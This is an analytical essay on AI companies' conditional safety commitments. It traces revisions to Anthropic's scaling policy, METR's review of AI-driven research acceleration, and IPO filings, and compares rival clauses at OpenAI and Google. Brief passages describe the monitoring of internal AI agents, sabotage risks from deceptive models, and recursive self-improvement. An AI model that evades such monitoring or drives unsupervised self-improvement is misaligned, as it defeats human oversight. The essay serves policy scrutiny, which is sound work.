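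Karnofsky thinks this could motivate people better than the old requirements did. He suggests that a runner trying to beat a personal best will go faster than one trying to set a world record. He counts the filters that stop users from getting help with biological weapons as a partial success for the old policy. Building them was hard but turned out to be achievable, though he is unsure whether they deserved all the effort. He concedes that embarrassment and a bad performance review are a weaker incentive than the possibility that the company will have to stop training.

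Anthropic first updated the Roadmap on 2 April 2026, five weeks after publication. It reported meeting two goals: launching a set of "moonshot" research projects on security, and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. Nothing in the update weakened Anthropic's commitments, but the two completed goals were probably among the easier ones, and neither required the company to give up anything it wanted. A goal that is running late and would delay a product will be a much better test of whether Anthropic keeps to the Roadmap.

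Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They cover all of its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk, including any that carry out large-scale research on their own. In each report, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also account for changes to the Roadmap and any goals it has missed.

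These reports give outsiders much more to dispute than an announcement that a model is at ASL-3, but they do not set a point at which Anthropic must stop. Anthropic could report that the risk was high, explain why it was going ahead anyway, and still comply fully with its policy. Having to explain a decision can improve it, but it was not enough for the participants in Boehne and Paese's property experiment. Chris Painter of METR, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, liked the emphasis on open reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

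Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one, and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. The reviewers see a nearly complete text. They may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no family, romantic or household ties to its staff. The company asks them to publish their assessment within 30 days. They can criticise a decision to go ahead but can't block it.

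Anthropic said that none of its models met these conditions in February 2026, although it had already begun trial reviews. In April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. This makes it harder for executives to avoid a review or pick a sympathetic reviewer, but even a damning review would not by itself require the company to stop.

### Was the pause ever the point?

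Karnofsky argues that critics have misunderstood what these policies were for. He lists three goals from his work with METR in 2023: to push companies to build safeguards urgently, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He lists a substantial voluntary pause under the heading "Not a core goal". He never thought such a pause was likely, and in February 2026 he did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this.

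Karnofsky says he is reporting his own thinking, and he did not work at Anthropic when it wrote version 1.0. In 2023, Anthropic itself singled out the pause as perhaps the most notable part of its policy. People can also promise something without wanting it to happen. A parent who threatens to turn the car round if the children keep fighting doesn't want to go home, but is still making a threat, and it works better if the children believe it.

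He accepts some of this. He writes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus before the Sirens, and that Anthropic is responsible for that. He mainly objects to the idea that loosening a commitment is dishonourable in itself. He wants people to judge each change on its merits, and warns that if companies can't correct a bad promise, they will follow its letter and resent its purpose. He also denies that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes, since he began pushing for this revision in February 2025 and it took a year. That is fair, because the old promise was hard enough to remove that it had some force, even if people inside the company could remove it with a determined effort.

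Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could still be right in some circumstances, and he has listed possible ones in a private document. He doesn't want to turn the list into a commitment, because the decision would depend heavily on the politics at the time and on what evidence others would find convincing. Habryka asked him to publish it. The list may help Karnofsky think clearly, but while it is private, nobody else can cite it if those circumstances arise.

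### The people who believed it

Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy committed the company in a way it couldn't later back out of, and that he should hold Anthropic to its thresholds. When someone complained in an online discussion that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, replied that they were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy.

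After the revision, Hubinger defended that reply, saying he had explained where the text drew its lines and had not claimed they would never change. Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user it has committed never to share private messages, then rewrites its privacy policy and shares them. Hubinger's defence may accurately describe the exchange, but most people who ask whether a company will pause want to know what it will do.

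Another commenter said the change broke a meaningful promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom. It would be hard to establish how many people chose a job or dropped a campaign because of the promise. It is easier to establish that the commitments generally seemed firm, because Anthropic employees have said so. Drake Thomas, who thinks version 3.0 is an improvement, wrote that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. In the exchange, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Thomas called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism.

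Very few of the critics wanted Anthropic to keep the promise simply because it had made it. Habryka thought that the old policy was unworkable and that the company was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should still answer for it. Mowshowitz largely agreed. He argued that the revision would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another's promises, and that Anthropic should stop using the word "commitment" for things it merely intends to do. He also said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period.

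Habryka estimated that about 60% of the talent and money in AI safety had gone into plans built on conditional promises, including the tests meant to trigger them, and he urged people to campaign for direct limits on AI development instead. Others in the thread thought his estimate was too high. Karnofsky drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same disappointment. He thought that since governments had shown so little interest in slowing AI down if it became dangerous, they would be even less interested in slowing it down immediately.

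The critics did credit Anthropic for its candour. Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep the promise, and thought this showed more integrity than quietly breaking it later or changing the text just before a release. Karnofsky had considered leaving the old policy in place until Anthropic needed an exception, but decided that other companies would learn from a last-minute change that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

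Anthropic made the admission before its models reached the thresholds, but well after it had begun discussing the change internally. Thomas dates early talk of something like version 3.0, open to staff across the company, to January 2025. In May, Anthropic issued version 2.2, which still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anyone who joined or supported the company because of that sentence over the next nine months did so while the person in charge of the rewrite was arguing for removing it.

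## What did developers do when a model neared a threshold?

Developers usually strengthened their safeguards and carried on, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each did in 2025 when their models came near a threshold. No developer is publicly known to have stopped because its framework obliged it to. The hardest case so far is Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The company said in August 2026 that it had not reached this threshold, and in November that it had. By then, its policy did not require a pause on reaching it.

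### Claude Opus 4 and the missing insiders

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same day. It could not show, as it had for every earlier model, that the model was well short of being able to give serious help with chemical or biological weapons. The rule Anthropic had adopted in 2024 required the safeguards in that case, even though it had not established that the model had this ability.

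This is probably the best example of an if-then commitment working as its designers hoped. The evidence was ambiguous, the burden of proof was on the company, and the company accepted the conclusion that required more safeguards. It had those safeguards ready, so it did not have to pause.

Eight days earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed what those safeguards had to protect against. Version 2.2 of its policy, effective 14 May, amended a footnote about the thieves that ASL-3 security did not have to stop. The old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The only insiders still in scope were those without access to the systems that process the model's weights.

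Suppose an engineer who works on those systems every day sells a copy of the weights to a criminal gang. Because no foreign state is involved, the old footnote did not explicitly exclude the engineer, but the new one did.

The generous reading is that Anthropic always meant ASL-3 to stop ordinary criminals and amateurs. A trusted engineer who decides to steal is among the hardest threats to stop, so the old footnote required more than the level was designed to provide. Anthropic also announced the edit and described it accurately, though it called the change minor. The less generous reading is that Anthropic lowered its standard because it found, as a launch approached, that it could not meet it.

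The timing fits the second reading, but it would also fit if Anthropic first read its footnotes closely when it had to certify that it complied with them. A reason to think such insiders were less dangerous than Anthropic had supposed would support the first reading, but the entry on its policy page describes the edit and gives no such reason.

The safeguards also had a gap. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters against help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the added danger was probably modest. But Anthropic missed the gap for eleven months, and when it disclosed the problem in August 2026, it revised its earlier risk rating upward, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*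 (2026) points out. Outsiders could not have known in 2025 that part of the promised protection was switched off.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and operate a computer. In the system card, the safety document it publishes with a model, OpenAI rated the agent "high" for biological and chemical weapons. It said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it took the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as high in cybersecurity. OpenAI released both models with additional safeguards.

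Google DeepMind uses early warnings that are supposed to go off before a model reaches a critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the warning for cyberattacks in the spring of 2025. Google thought a later version might reach the critical level within months, and sped up its work on protections. In August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the warning for help with weapons, and Google released it with further protections.

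All these decisions leaned towards caution, though a developer that wanted to avoid its commitments could easily have argued that ambiguous tests proved nothing. But caution was fairly easy, because each company could add filters and monitoring and still release its product. We therefore can't infer much from these cases about what a developer would do if a model crossed a threshold and the safeguards were still a year away.

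### Too close to rule out

Automated AI research is harder to deal with than pathogen risks because a filter cannot solve the problem. A company can block questions about pathogens without losing many customers, but it wants its models to do AI research, and the danger comes from models that do it well.

From March 2025, Anthropic had two thresholds for AI research and development. A model would cross the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the upper one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. If a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from the model pursuing unintended goals and explained how the company had dealt with them.

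On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower threshold. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements that were "more subjective than we would like". It had said much the same about Opus 4.5. When it launched that model, it promised to write a report on sabotage risks for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published the Opus 4.6 report alongside its conclusion about the threshold.

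Doing much of the required work while the trigger is in doubt is sensible. Anthropic chose differently with Opus 4, when it treated the threshold as crossed because it could not rule that out. The February ruling did not obviously break the rule, since "increasingly difficult" does not mean impossible, but it must have come close.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole scheme, including the general promise to pause. The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer include one for entry-level research. It is partly replaced by a threshold for AI systems with enough access and skill at deception to commit serious sabotage, and Anthropic promises to describe the risk from these systems in its regular Risk Reports. The automated-research threshold is now much higher and is met when a model could replace the company's entire research staff or when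 the pace of progress doubles. A model that could do every junior researcher's job would have crossed the old lower threshold but might not cross the new one. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

### What has to double

Version 3.0 described the dangerous pace as one that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers told Anthropic that this could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were getting twice as much done. In version 3.1, from April 2026, the company said it meant the improvement in capabilities. It called this a clarification that did not significantly change the substance.

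The choice matters a great deal, because researchers can become twice as productive long before progress doubles. In Anthropic's example in version 3.4, computing power might triple in a normal year and better algorithms might make each unit of it three times as effective, for a ninefold improvement (3 × 3). Two normal years would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled only if that much improvement happens in one year.

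Suppose AI assistants help the researchers fit two years of work on algorithms into one, while the supply of chips grows as before. Algorithms improve ninefold and computing power triples, for a total gain of 27 times. That would normally take a year and a half, so the company is only halfway to doubling its pace. Doubling it would require a gain of 81 times, which without extra chips means three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one.

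On the other reading, Anthropic might have passed the threshold by the summer. The company had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put that figure into several standard economic models, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

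Anthropic's clarification in April settled a question that would have become very awkward by July. The clarification was probably still honest, because the original sentence refers to compressing AI progress, which more naturally means results than effort. Anthropic also explained publicly which reading it had ruled out.

Version 3.4, from July, contains further conditions. Progress must be twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring more acceleration if it continues.

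Some of these phrases make the threshold harder to reach. The first also makes it harder for outsiders to check, because only Anthropic can say how much progress it would have expected to make without AI, whereas anyone can argue about progress from 2018 to 2024. Two other phrases make the threshold easier to reach. Anthropic need only find it "plausible" that automation is responsible, and the words "observe or expect" allow the threshold to be met before the doubling happens. Google's version, by contrast, covers only a model that has already been used to speed up research.

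Anthropic has dropped an older protection, the 2024 rule that put the burden of proof on the company. It now considers the threshold for automated research met "if we determine" that one of its conditions holds. In a case of real doubt, the old rule favored treating the threshold as met, while the new one treats it as not met until Anthropic decides otherwise.

Anthropic also changed its higher threshold for weapons in version 3.3, released in May. In 2025, the threshold covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. It now covers models that could substitute for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, so that a team with millions of dollars could create a weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. Anthropic said it aimed to "better track the threat model of concern". The new threshold includes help to teams with less money than a state,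 but the help must be of a more specific kind.

### Just under two

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems, which had made research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

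ai.rud.is noticed that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction than in February. Its best tests of research tasks had saturated, meaning that the models now did so well on them that the scores no longer said much. The company was left with indirect evidence, such as trends in overall scores and what its staff told it.

The public version of Anthropic's report was more confident than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes both. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

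METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, meaning 1.97 years of progress per year. "Less than 2" was therefore true, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. That seems right, because the indicator is too unreliable for a margin of 0.03 to offer much reassurance.

We know about the discrepancy because Anthropic shared the private report and let METR publish the figure, which counts in the company's favour. But for nearly three months the public had only the published sentence, and anyone who relied on it would have thought the threshold was further off than Anthropic did.

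### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In May, METR (2026) had already published a review of the original and updated versions of the equivalent section in Anthropic's February report, and expected the company to revise its public text to match. The autumn investigation was much more extensive. From 12 August to 29 October, four METR researchers worked with scores for unreleased models, internal measures of training, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. They did not get to try the models themselves.

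In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". It did not claim they probably had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR also said most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

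Someone can think a model probably hasn't crossed a threshold and still find it plausible that it has, for example if they put the chance at 35%. A stopping rule has to specify what happens in that situation, and Anthropic's rule no longer specified it.

The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how fast Anthropic was progressing by the autumn. Its main public evidence is an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR plotted the scores over time, with a change of slope in October 2025, after which they rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

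The threshold of two is well inside that interval, so the figure cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed it. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the error in each model's score, so the real uncertainty is larger. If METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, the estimate could fall anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic had also progressed fairly slowly for a time before late 2025, which may exaggerate the speed-up that followed.

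The estimated acceleration also depends on where the line is assumed to bend. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported an acceleration of 1.86 if the change began with Opus 4.5 and 4.28 if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

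METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It thought other factors had mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. If the pace had exactly doubled, then on the simplest accounting AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the earlier rate. That is less than double, but version 3.4 requires only that the doubling be substantially attributable to automation, and 80% would surely qualify.

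Staff perceived a much larger effect. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double what they had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. METR gave these polls little weight. Someone who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the computers to run it, and the experiment may fail.

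Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released but that were already helping its staff. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that when METR included the most recent internal models, the estimated acceleration rose to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had given in a recent system card. Anyone judging the pace from public releases would have seen an earlier stage of the work.

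Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who said the threshold appeared to have been crossed, based on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy. This does not contradict how most researchers leaned about July, because the report Cotra read was about October, when Anthropic had newer models.

Very few outsiders can judge who is right. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could list kinds of evidence that were missing and say whether its conclusions depended on them, but could not show readers the evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown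 Calls* (2026), that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap.

That is a good argument for hiding the methods. It is a weaker argument for hiding other redacted material, such as a forecast of a future model's scores, because knowing that a rival expects to be faster does not tell a company how to become faster. There may be other reasons that were also redacted.

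METR is not fully independent either. It takes no payment for evaluations, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the companies give it access and free use of their models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes critics who doubt that an organisation relying on Anthropic's cooperation can act as a check on Anthropic. In this case METR publicly disagreed with the emphasis of Anthropic's report, which is some evidence that it can act as a check on the company.

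### Three filings in fifteen days

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. US companies doing this must file a registration statement describing their business and its risks, which they amend as the sale approaches. Anthropic twice changed the passage on the pace of its research in its statement.

| Filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
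| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold; it had not designated any current model as exceeding it; it had in the past missed an acceleration until afterwards |
| 10 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

Zinner compares the wording of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with that of its two amendments. In the second amendment, Anthropic said its determination was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on anything it had observed in current models. It also deleted the sentence saying it had not designated any current models.

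The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card saying that the company did not think this model met the threshold, but was uncertain. Zinner is right that the two statements are consistent, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. One of the policy's better features is that it allows Anthropic to act on what it expects. As Anthropic told investors, much of the evidence arrives late, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is finished.

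Anthropic acted on a forecast about future models, without waiting to see whether it came true. Nobody else can examine that forecast, because Anthropic did not tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

The determination also appeared in an odd place, Anthropic's 10 November filing. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported that the filing's main news was the price range for the shares. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. McCandlish had promised on 5 November to publish Anthropic's own analysis of its standing against the policy in the coming weeks, so the company may have been waiting for that report. But it is reasonable to suspect that Anthropic told investors first because they can sue over a misleading prospectus, a risk that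 a late update to a voluntary policy doesn't carry in the same way.

Anthropic deserves some credit for finding that it had met one of its most serious thresholds and for telling buyers so nine days before trading began. It could have put off the question until after the sale by pointing to the leaning of most researchers, to an interval that ran from 1.5 to 2.8, or to its own uncertainty. Karnofsky had argued that staff would judge thresholds more honestly once a pause no longer depended on the answer. The finding is consistent with his argument, but one would also expect it if admitting that a threshold had been met now did the company little harm.

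### What the policy then required

For a company that had met the threshold, version 3.4 mostly prescribed goals already in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, such as the security projects and the central records. It also called for systematic tests of how the models behave, partly by examining their internal workings, and for reports on all of this, reviewed by at least one credible outside party. Anthropic was already doing much of it, so meeting the threshold required fewer new steps than the word "trigger" suggests. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says the company planned to have taken these steps by the time it met the threshold, so it is more useful to ask whether it had done so.

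There is some evidence of progress on record-keeping. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in August about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring system checked each action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and sent about 50 urgent cases a week to human reviewers. This monitoring is substantial, but it covers only the agents' actions, and the plan also calls for monitoring the humans.

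The stronger demands are among the policy's recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic has not promised to meet them alone. Anthropic thinks a developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even top state-backed attackers could not steal or misuse its models. The developer should also be able to show that employees with the highest access, up to the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had ruled those insiders out of scope in version 2.2, eighteen months earlier.

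The outside review may not have been mandatory yet. The policy's detailed rules require it only when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a highly capable model. Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of models it expected to build, and that its newest released model fell short. On a literal reading, a company can meet the threshold this way even if none of its existing models does.

In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications and would report further. Under version 2.2, the old promise not to go ahead without adequate safeguards would have applied to the same finding. Anthropic could still have argued that its safeguards were adequate, but it would have had to do so before continuing.

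Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that Anthropic's core plan was to have AI improve AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if the plan failed. That would give Anthropic an unusually strong reason to want to cross a threshold for this capability.

### Six weeks

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Smaller-scale research would continue.

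Under the policy, meeting the threshold did not by itself require Anthropic to take any of these steps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented them as first steps towards following five principles that he wants governments to make law, and said no incident had prompted the delay. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe AI could not be built safely.

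The connection with the threshold is therefore indirect. One of the five principles is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people, the danger that the automated-research threshold was written to detect. In the same sentence as the report on Anthropic's standing against its policy, McCandlish had also promised "new steps" to strengthen safety and security. It would be surprising if Anthropic, having met such a threshold on 10 November, had not considered it when delaying training on 30 November, but an outsider cannot cite the delay as a result of the commitment.

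The 14-day wait is a small measure, but it rightly targets the use of models inside the company, which is also the concern of the August report and METR's findings. A new model can start speeding up work on the next one as soon as staff can use it, and rules tied to public release don't prevent that.

The training delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by less than six weeks, because other research continues in the meantime. But if Anthropic's work on security and alignment during the delay makes the next model safer, the benefit could be greater than that of the postponement alone.

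## Does a rival's progress justify dropping the condition?

A rival's progress can justify dropping the condition, but only if stopping alone would leave the world no safer, which nobody can measure with much confidence. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each written clauses that let them relax or suspend a commitment because of what rivals have released or may soon release. The clauses differ most in what they require when a developer is unsure how its rivals are behaving.

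### What the clauses allow

OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, has the clearest conditions. It applies when another company develops or releases a model at OpenAI's high or critical level without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area of risk. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to back that up.

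Critics objected to the clause at the time (Fortune, 2025). One weakness is that the rival's safeguards become the new minimum. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could meet the minimum with very few, though it would still have to judge that the overall risk had not risen. If every developer adopted the same rule, each could reduce its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

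A second passage has no such conditions. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough for a release, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. OpenAI could therefore treat a rival's carelessness as a reason to approve an ordinary release. It promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, so readers might learn if this happens.

Google treats rivals as one consideration among several. Under version 3.0 of its framework, reviewers may take into account what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that if similar models have few protections, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". It may also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security at least matches that of comparable models. Google doesn't have to announce that it has relied on such a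 comparison, or protect its models better than rivals do. Version 3.1 keeps this reasoning and extends it to Google's new, lower threshold for weapons.

Marginal risk is a sensible idea in some cases. If anyone can download an unprotected model that explains how to make a pathogen, an attacker gains little by tricking Google's model into giving the same explanation. Google leaves other companies' models out of the factors it lists for deciding whether to deploy a model that has reached its AI research thresholds. That seems right, because a model that speeds up Google's research is no safer when a competitor has one too.

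Anthropic had dropped its general promise to stop, so the clauses in Appendix A of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy set out when it would still delay, rather than when it could set a promise aside.

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

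- **Its competitors are careful.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

- **A competitor has found a better protection.** If Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, but won't necessarily delay.

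That leaves out the case where rivals are close behind and at least one is careless. This may well be the most likely case, and Anthropic has not promised to delay in it.

| Question | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be true of rivals? | One has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Similar models have weak protections | None is close, or all the close ones are careful |
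| What follows? | OpenAI may lower its safeguards | Google may accept weaker protections | Anthropic must delay until it can show the risk is contained, or has matched its rivals |
| What if the company is unsure? | The safeguards stay | Reviewers weigh it up | No delay |
| Who judges? | Chief executive or delegate; board may reverse | An "appropriate governance function" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust |

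Companies rarely know much about each other's unreleased models, so it matters what each company must do when it lacks evidence about its rivals. Without that evidence, OpenAI can't relax its condition, whereas Anthropic doesn't have to stop. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

At all three companies, insiders make this judgement. Anthropic has the best procedure. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. The report must then cover how rivals compare, the benefits of continuing, and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The company also promises to say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

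### Would stopping alone help?

The argument for clauses that let a developer drop the condition because of a rival's progress is based on the total risk from all developers. Anthropic's old policy committed it to making its own models acceptably safe whatever other developers did, but the public needs protection from every developer's models. If a careful company stops and the others carry on, the least careful may determine how fast AI advances. The company that stopped also loses revenue, staff and the chance to do safety research on the most capable models.

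A developer that stops may also lose influence. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. In February 2026, Semafor quoted an Anthropic executive who thought it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

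If all this is right, even someone who only wanted to prevent a catastrophe might sometimes choose to keep going.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if two developers both continue and 3% if both stop. If the more careful one stopped alone, it would remove the 4 percentage points of risk that come from its own model. But its rival would gain customers and staff and face less pressure to match the careful developer's safeguards, which would add some risk back. Stopping alone would lower the chance of catastrophe to 9% if that added 3 points, but raise it to 11% if it added 5.

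So the case for stopping alone depends on whether the rival's response adds 3 points or 5. Nobody can estimate the effect that precisely, and a company that wants to continue will find it easy to believe the higher figure. Anthropic claimed only that a lone pause "could" make the world less safe.

The example also leaves out the possibility that the rival stops too. In the pessimistic version, stopping alone raises the risk to 11%. If the rival has a probability *p* of following, the overall risk is 3*p* + 11(1 − *p*) percent. This is below 10% when *p* is more than one in eight, so stopping first would then be worthwhile.

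Similar arithmetic can support continuing. Suppose stopping alone would reduce the risk to 9%, but a company that stays at the frontier has a chance *r* of causing a joint stop that would not otherwise happen. Continuing then carries a risk of (10 − 7*r*)%, which is below 9% if *r* is more than one in seven. A developer that uses this argument should be able to say what it is doing to achieve the joint stop, which is why Anthropic's duty to report on its advocacy is useful.

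The example also shows a problem with marginal risk. Suppose the risk is 10% if both developers continue, 9% if only one stops, whichever it is, and 3% if both stop. Each developer can truthfully say that continuing adds only one percentage point, but together they add seven. Honest reviewers at both companies could each decide that their own model adds very little, and approve a combined risk that neither would have accepted.

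### The dollar auction

In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik described an auction for a one-dollar bill in which the two highest bidders both pay what they bid, but only the highest gets the dollar.

Suppose Ann has bid 95 cents and Ben has bid a dollar. If Ann gives up, she loses 95 cents. If she bids $1.05 and wins, she loses only 5 cents, so another bid looks sensible. Ben can now give up and lose a dollar, or bid $1.10 and lose 10 cents if he wins. Every bid makes sense as a response to the one before it, provided the other person then gives up. But if Ben stops here, Ann has paid $1.05 for a dollar and Ben has paid a dollar for nothing. They would have done much better to agree at the start that one of them would bid 5 cents and split the profit with the other.

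AI developers are in a similar position if being second is worth much less than being first. Each has already spent heavily, and another training run may look cheaper than losing its place. But the analogy is imperfect, because companies in second place still sell plenty of AI, and the technology brings benefits that a one-dollar prize does not. The analogy also understates the harm, since Ann and Ben lose only their own money, while a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who weren't competing.

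What could end such a race depends on how much each company wants to lead. In the version where the risk is 9% if only one developer stops, suppose each company considers falling behind as bad as 4 extra points of risk, and getting ahead as good as 4 fewer. If its rival continues, it will continue too, because stopping would reduce the risk by only 1 point. If it is sure its rival has stopped, it will also stop, because continuing would add 6 points of risk for a lead worth 4. These companies therefore mainly need a reliable way to check whether the other has stopped.

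Now suppose the lead is worth 7 points to each of them. Both will continue whatever the other does, and they will end up at 10% although both would prefer 3%. These companies need somebody who can punish whichever one breaks the agreement, as well as a way to check.

### Nobody was surprised that there were rivals

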